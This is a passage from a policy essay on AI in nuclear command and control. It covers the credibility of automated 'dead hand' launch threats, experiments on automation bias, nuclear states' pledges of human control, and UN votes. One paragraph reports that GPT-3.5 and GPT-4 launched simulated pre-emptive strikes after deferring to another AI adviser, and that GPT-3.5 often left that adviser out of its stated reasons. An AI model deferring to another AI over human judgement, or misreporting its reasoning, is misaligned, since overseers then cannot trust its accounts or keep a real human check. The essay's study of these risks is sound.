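Bluffing, meanwhile, carries very little risk. Suppose that one leader in 100 in Putin's position would really switch on such a system, and that half of the others would falsely claim to have done so. Only about 2% of such claims would then be true. If lying were risky enough that only one in 20 of the others tried it, about 17% would be true.

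Schwartz and Horowitz reply, correctly, that a claim does not have to be certain to have an effect. In the invented game, where a crash was 100 times as bad as losing, even a 2% chance was enough to make a driver swerve. But if NATO's governments thought abandoning Estonia was a fifth as bad as a nuclear attack, crossing the line would have to raise the risk by 20 percentage points to make them back down, and neither 2% nor 17% would be enough on its own.

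Several things could make a state's claim to have an automatic launch system more believable. Recent progress in AI has removed most doubts about whether a state could build one. A leader who was losing a war, or who was known to distrust his generals, might seem desperate enough to use it. Announcing the system publicly would put his reputation at stake, because a leader who had lied about automation once would find it harder to convince anyone the next time. Evidence from spies or intercepted messages would probably be the most convincing, because the state would not appear to have chosen to reveal it, although the state could have planted it.

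An automatic launch system cannot make a threat believable if it is kept secret. This problem is central to the plot of the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that starts a nuclear war automatically. As The India Forum (2025) recounts, the machine cannot deter anyone who doesn't know about it. Perimeter stayed secret until after the Cold War, so it could not have deterred the United States. A secret back-up may still be useful to a state that only wants to be sure of retaliating.

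The enemy also has to know what will set the machine off. NATO might set off a vaguely described trigger by accident, but if Russia describes it precisely, NATO can act just short of it. The threat in the experiments covers missiles and strike aircraft, which seems to leave room for ground troops, artillery and supplies. Schelling described the same weakness in Berlin. The Western commitment to the western sectors was clear and the Soviet Union respected it, but the commitment to the city as a whole was loose enough that the Wall could go up without a fight.

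### What a threatened state could do

A state that could face a threat of automatic launch does best to act before that threat is in place, while the other side still has the last clear chance to avoid war. For example, Britain leads the NATO force already stationed in Estonia. Like the Cold War garrison in Berlin, this force makes it harder for Britain to stand aside during an invasion, because British soldiers would be among the first to die. Russia would have to take that into account before invading. If Russia had already invaded and switched on an automatic launcher, NATO would have to decide whether to risk triggering it.

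Schwartz and Horowitz call a stronger second strike the surest protection. It can influence the person who decides whether to turn the computer on, but not a computer that is already running, because the program will fire regardless of retaliation. A threatened state could reinforce this influence by announcing that it would treat an automatic launch as that person's own decision. Relying on a second strike is in some tension with their theory, in which the certainty of retaliation makes ordinary threats unbelievable and automation tempting. A secure second strike would still limit what a threatener could hope to gain.

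They also suggest that states announce in advance that they would impose sanctions on any country caught building such a system, and that NATO rehearse its response in wargames. The right response would depend on how good the intelligence was and how much the territory mattered. A government that had not thought this through beforehand would be more likely to believe a false claim to have such a system, or to dismiss a true one.

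A state facing such a threat could also refuse to listen. Schelling noted that a threat cannot work on someone who can't hear or understand it, and that the threatener may then not bother to make it. Refusing to listen is a decent tactic against a bluff, but it is the worst one against a real automatic launch system, which can deter only a state that knows about it. Building an automatic system in reply is almost as bad, because then neither side can back down.

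Agreements could discourage states from automating launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes a commitment by the main nuclear states to keep human control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, together with talks on "firebreaks", automated limits that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A state that wanted its enemies to think it could not stop a launch would be the least likely to install such limits. Schwartz and Horowitz doubt that anyone could verify a ban on automatic launch, but they propose that each country also write the ban into domestic law. A leader who then announced an automatic launcher would be either lying or admitting to a crime under that law. Schelling had also discussed using domestic law this way, and credited the lawyer Roger Fisher with the idea that governments can enforce international obligations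 against themselves.

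## Whether a human check can be kept, and what states have promised

Most governments say that people should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, using information from machines. A person can then stop a false alarm from causing a launch, and if the leaders die, a bunker crew or a submarine commander takes over instead of a computer. But this helps only if the person would sometimes disbelieve the machine, because an officer who accepts every warning only delays the launch by a few minutes.

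### Why people go along with machines

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. They may act on a wrong warning, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The bias often starts as a sensible habit, since checking a good machine takes effort and rarely finds anything wrong. Better machines can therefore make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people made more of these errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

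Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and officers reject nine in ten false alarms. They will then accept one about once in 100,000 days. If engineers make false alarms ten times rarer, but officers come to trust the system so much that they reject none, they will still accept one about once in 100,000 days.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to faults in the automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The organisation chose that practice, so it would be unfair to blame the deaths on gullible operators.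 Training individuals to be sceptical also does little good if their procedures require them to trust the machine.

People can also be too sceptical of machines. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An officer in a nuclear crisis could make the same kind of mistake by distrusting a system that correctly reported no attack.

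### Three experiments

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, five of them nuclear powers. Participants had to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

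People changed 23% of their answers after advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The evidence for the rise is stronger than for the fall, because very few participants were near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Because the advice was sometimes right, a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, and these figures measure reliance on AI more than bias.

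Three years later, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

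This is encouraging evidence that military training helps, though other explanations are possible. The cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for skill at the task. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, when more people had used AI.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which is probably a large overestimate. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The percentages are based on 516 trials, which is close to that total, so they seem to include trials in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues accept that people may have kept their answers because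 they were confident in them rather than because they distrusted the AI.

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is normally sensible, but nuclear warning software would also have an excellent test record, and tests on familiar events are a poor guide to how a classifier will handle an unfamiliar one.

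A much smaller experiment tested something closer to a launch decision. In it, 113 people faced five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators and a time limit of one minute and 45 seconds. They estimated the chance of a North Korean attack and chose whether to strike first. Participants were split into three groups, two of which also saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI assessment put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

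| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| AI adviser that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI adviser that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

Among the 113 participants, these percentages represent 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. With groups this small, the reliable adviser's true effect could be anything from about 5 to 40 percentage points. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a person, so the result may show deference to any adviser with a good record. Listening to an adviser that has been right four times is not foolish, but the AI used only indicators that participants could see for themselves, and its 67%, even if correct, would have been a poor reason to start a nuclear war.

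The same test on two language models from that period suggests that a second AI may be a weak check on the first. Without an adviser, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 launched in the fifth crisis. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. GPT-3.5's stated reasons did not include the adviser in five of its nine launches.

### What ten minutes does to the remedies

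In that experiment, seeing the AI fail once removed the effect. Trainers could easily copy this by planting machine errors in exercises. But the lesson may fade, since participants saw the failure minutes before the test, while an officer might have to recall it after years of correct warnings. Too many planted errors could also teach crews to dismiss the warning of a real attack.

Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective ways for software to present its output make people engage critically with it and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

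Training can be done before a crisis, but independent checking has to happen during it, when time is short. On the American launch schedule, warning teams have about three minutes for this checking and the president has two to seven. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, when they had less time or could see less of the aircraft.

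Presidents would probably be the weakest part of the human check. They don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so they would never have seen the software fail, and they would receive its conclusions as part of a briefing. Warning officers are best placed to catch an error, provided they can see sensor data that the software has not processed. Officers could dismiss the alarms of 1980 because they had a separate display.

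AI may also leave fewer people to notice a mistake. Using Maven Smart System, the US military's AI targeting software, a team of 20 matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. AI also greatly shortened the time targeting took in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026. In that campaign, a strike on 28 February hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Agahi uses the strike to illustrate the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them.

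### What the nuclear states have said

The Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, collects the nuclear states' public statements. The table gives the key wording of each.

| State | Date | Wording | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy |
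| United States, Britain and France | August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint working paper |
| United States | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Nuclear Posture Review |
| United States and China | November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Affirmation by Biden and Xi |
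| United States | December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Act of Congress |
| Pakistan | After December 2024 | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Submission to the UN |
| China | November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | White paper on arms control |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Speech at the Conference on Disarmament |
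| Russia | May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report, unofficial translation |

None of these promises is a treaty, and only one is law. Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action. It does not ban any particular system, but it appears to rule out the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed for an American dead hand. Their argument that the president has already decided does not resolve the conflict, because the law also requires human action in carrying out the decision.

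The American, British and French statements of 2022 are broader than the Biden–Xi statement because they cover the actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. AI Frontiers describes Biden and Xi as agreeing that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch, which is much firmer than the statement's affirmation of a "need" for human control. Shanahan calls the consensus encouraging but non-binding. China's endorsement is still significant, since War on the Rocks' interview with Scharre and Depp describes it as "a valuable first step" and the main progress since 2024.

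"Human in the loop" has a fairly clear meaning in American military use. A 2012 Pentagon definition requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the machine, but it can act without permission. The rejected Soviet timer, which would have triggered a launch unless somebody stopped it, would have put a person on the loop. "Human control", the phrase in the Biden–Xi and Indian statements, could describe either arrangement.

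Russia has been the most guarded of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control was an important constraint on weapons with AI. But it opposed writing "meaningful human control" and similar terms into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. The Arms Control Association also says that states have no agreed definitions, so the objection has some basis, though it is convenient for Russia. Russia's statement of May 2026 does not promise that a person will authorise every launch, and the fact sheet quotes nothing from Russia about Perimeter. A "decisive role" for people would fit a system in which officers in a bunker make the final decision, and it might also fit one that launches by itself once the leaders have switched it on.

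The fact sheet has no statement from Israel or North Korea. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea's nuclear law has a clause on automatic retaliation, which suggests the country would not keep a human check on every launch.

### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly "demands" that states keep human control and oversight over these systems. It also "urges" nuclear states to publish policies affirming that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies. Such a resolution cannot bind states, even though it uses the word "demands".

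The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the official UN record, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

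These votes are not evidence of support for automatic launch. The resolution takes note of the American, Chinese, British and French statements on human control, but it also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use and demands oversight of the whole command system. A nuclear government could object to either of these last two passages. Washington's reasons are clearer for a companion resolution on military AI in general, which it supported in 2024 and opposed in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation as warning against "creating a global governance regime" for a critical technology.

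The companion resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. In the speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), the head of the Arms Control Association, calls the talks inconclusive. The 2026 NPT review conference also ended without an agreed outcome, for the third time in a row. In its report to that conference, the Trump administration repeated the American promise to keep a human in the loop "in all cases".

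The most recent appeals have come from people and states without nuclear weapons. In July, Nobel laureates and other participants at an assembly in Rome adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear war. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* says that an earlier 2025 declaration from Chicago had more specific proposals for keeping human control. At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear states to ensure human control over their weapons. None of the nine attended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use* (2026).

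### What the promises leave open

A president could keep every one of these promises and still launch because of a machine's mistake, since the promises do not specify how much of the advice may come from AI. Kimball describes a possible system in which algorithms give the president a menu of "adaptive targeting" options after an attack. The president could choose any option on the menu, but the software would have generated the menu. The head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's analysis of large amounts of data. This makes the possibility of AI advice on a launch less hypothetical, though it does not show that anyone receives such advice.

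The promises are just as vague about sensors. If software reduces satellite and radar data to a single confidence score, an officer who reads the score and telephones the president is in the loop, but can check the score only if the screen shows more than that. The 2022 wording about "informing" a decision could cover this step, but it requires only that people be involved, not that they see the underlying data.

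Nobody has a good way to verify the promises either. Lin includes the difficulty of verifying international agreements among five principles for using AI with nuclear weapons, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no means of confirming human control over one another's weapons. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to confirm that a person must approve a launch, they would need access to some of a state's most secret equipment, and the state could change the software after they left. A state that removed human approval in order to make a threat would find the removal just as hard to prove.

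Governments can also change these commitments, since a president can replace a posture review and Congress can amend a law. According to Shanahan, the American draft of the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI called for human control over nuclear use, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. It does ask states to train personnel to reduce automation bias, which none of the statements in the table mentions. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024. The Irregular Warfare Center reports that it still stands but seems to get little attention.

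Even a sincere policy may not last through a crisis. Leaders have the strongest reason to automate retaliation when they think an attack is close, which is also when a statement made years earlier at a review conference is likely to matter least.

### Would leaders ever give the decision away?

Some analysts think states give up nothing by making these promises, because no leader would break them. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit". AI Frontiers argues that politicians are too confident in their own judgement to let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, or to follow its advice when they disagree. It points out that Chinese procedure reserves the launch order for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. It also cites a study of more than 9,000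 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

The argument is persuasive for a machine that would overrule a living president, but weaker for a dead hand, because leaders have delegated the launch decision before. Eisenhower's predelegation and the Soviet Perimeter system both let officers decide if the leaders no longer could. The Chinese study is reassuring about ordinary purchasing, but a state would be unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear project in a published request.

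A leader could also keep the formal authority to launch but in effect give up the decision. Shanahan thinks that decision-makers may not know how far AI has shaped their view of a crisis, and may have no time to ask. AI Frontiers says that leaders would not follow a machine against their own judgement, but a president who first hears of an attack from an AI-assisted briefing has not yet formed a judgement of it. The same article notes that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, so confidence in their own judgement offers little protection if software supplies those ideas. War on the Rocks likewise argues that avoiding a machine takeover of the weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch.

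The experiments do not support the most pessimistic version of this reply, because about two-thirds of the participants in the North Korean scenarios refused to strike even when a reliable AI recommended it. An adviser that triples the chance of a wrong launch still leaves the decision to a person, but it greatly weakens the human check.

### Making human control operational

Nuclear fail-safe reviews are one way to find out how well the human check works. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that human judgement is central to decisions and that engineers can adequately test the technology. The people who build advanced AI also mostly don't understand nuclear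 operations, and nuclear operators mostly don't understand advanced AI. Reviewers would therefore have to start by establishing where AI is already in use.

Such a review could also measure automation bias directly, by having trainers present warning crews with realistic false alarms and count how many they pass on as real. The earlier illustration of a nuclear-safety target assumed that officers would mistake one false warning in 100 for a real one. By the rule for rare failures, 300 planted alarms without a mistake would support an error rate no higher than that with 95% confidence. A large warning organisation could run that many exercises within a few years, whereas testing an automatic launcher would take centuries. Officers who suspected an exercise might behave more calmly than they would in a crisis, so the results could understate the error rate. The exercises would also need separate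 equipment, to avoid a repeat of the false attack warning of November 1979.

Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. This would take little effort, and a president would know which conclusions deserve a second look. It would miss unlabeled machine-written reports, so Shanahan also wants studies that trace AI's influence through conventional weapons, sensors and intelligence systems before a crisis.

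Kimball has the most concrete list of limits for 2026. Nuclear states would keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch systems, and would not use AI to choose nuclear targets. The first limit would reliably prevent software from launching a missile by itself, but it would not protect against a false warning shown to the president on a screen, because a person would then be the link between the warning and the launch. The second limit would apply to the advice a president gets, but it would be harder to enforce, since planners may use AI to prepare the intelligence from which they pick targets by hand.

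Kimball also wants nuclear states to abandon plans that call for prompt retaliation. This would help more than any rule about software, because it would give people time to check the software's output. It would be a much bigger sacrifice for a state that relies on vulnerable silos than for one with secure submarines.

The other proposals concern what states tell each other. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. As of July 2026, the association knew of no active talks among the main nuclear states on doing this. Kimball suggests that these states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools they use in nuclear command. Governments would refuse to describe their software if doing so could help an enemy attack it. They could more easily report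 how they keep warning systems separate from launch systems, or how often they test their crews with false alarms, because neither would help an enemy much.
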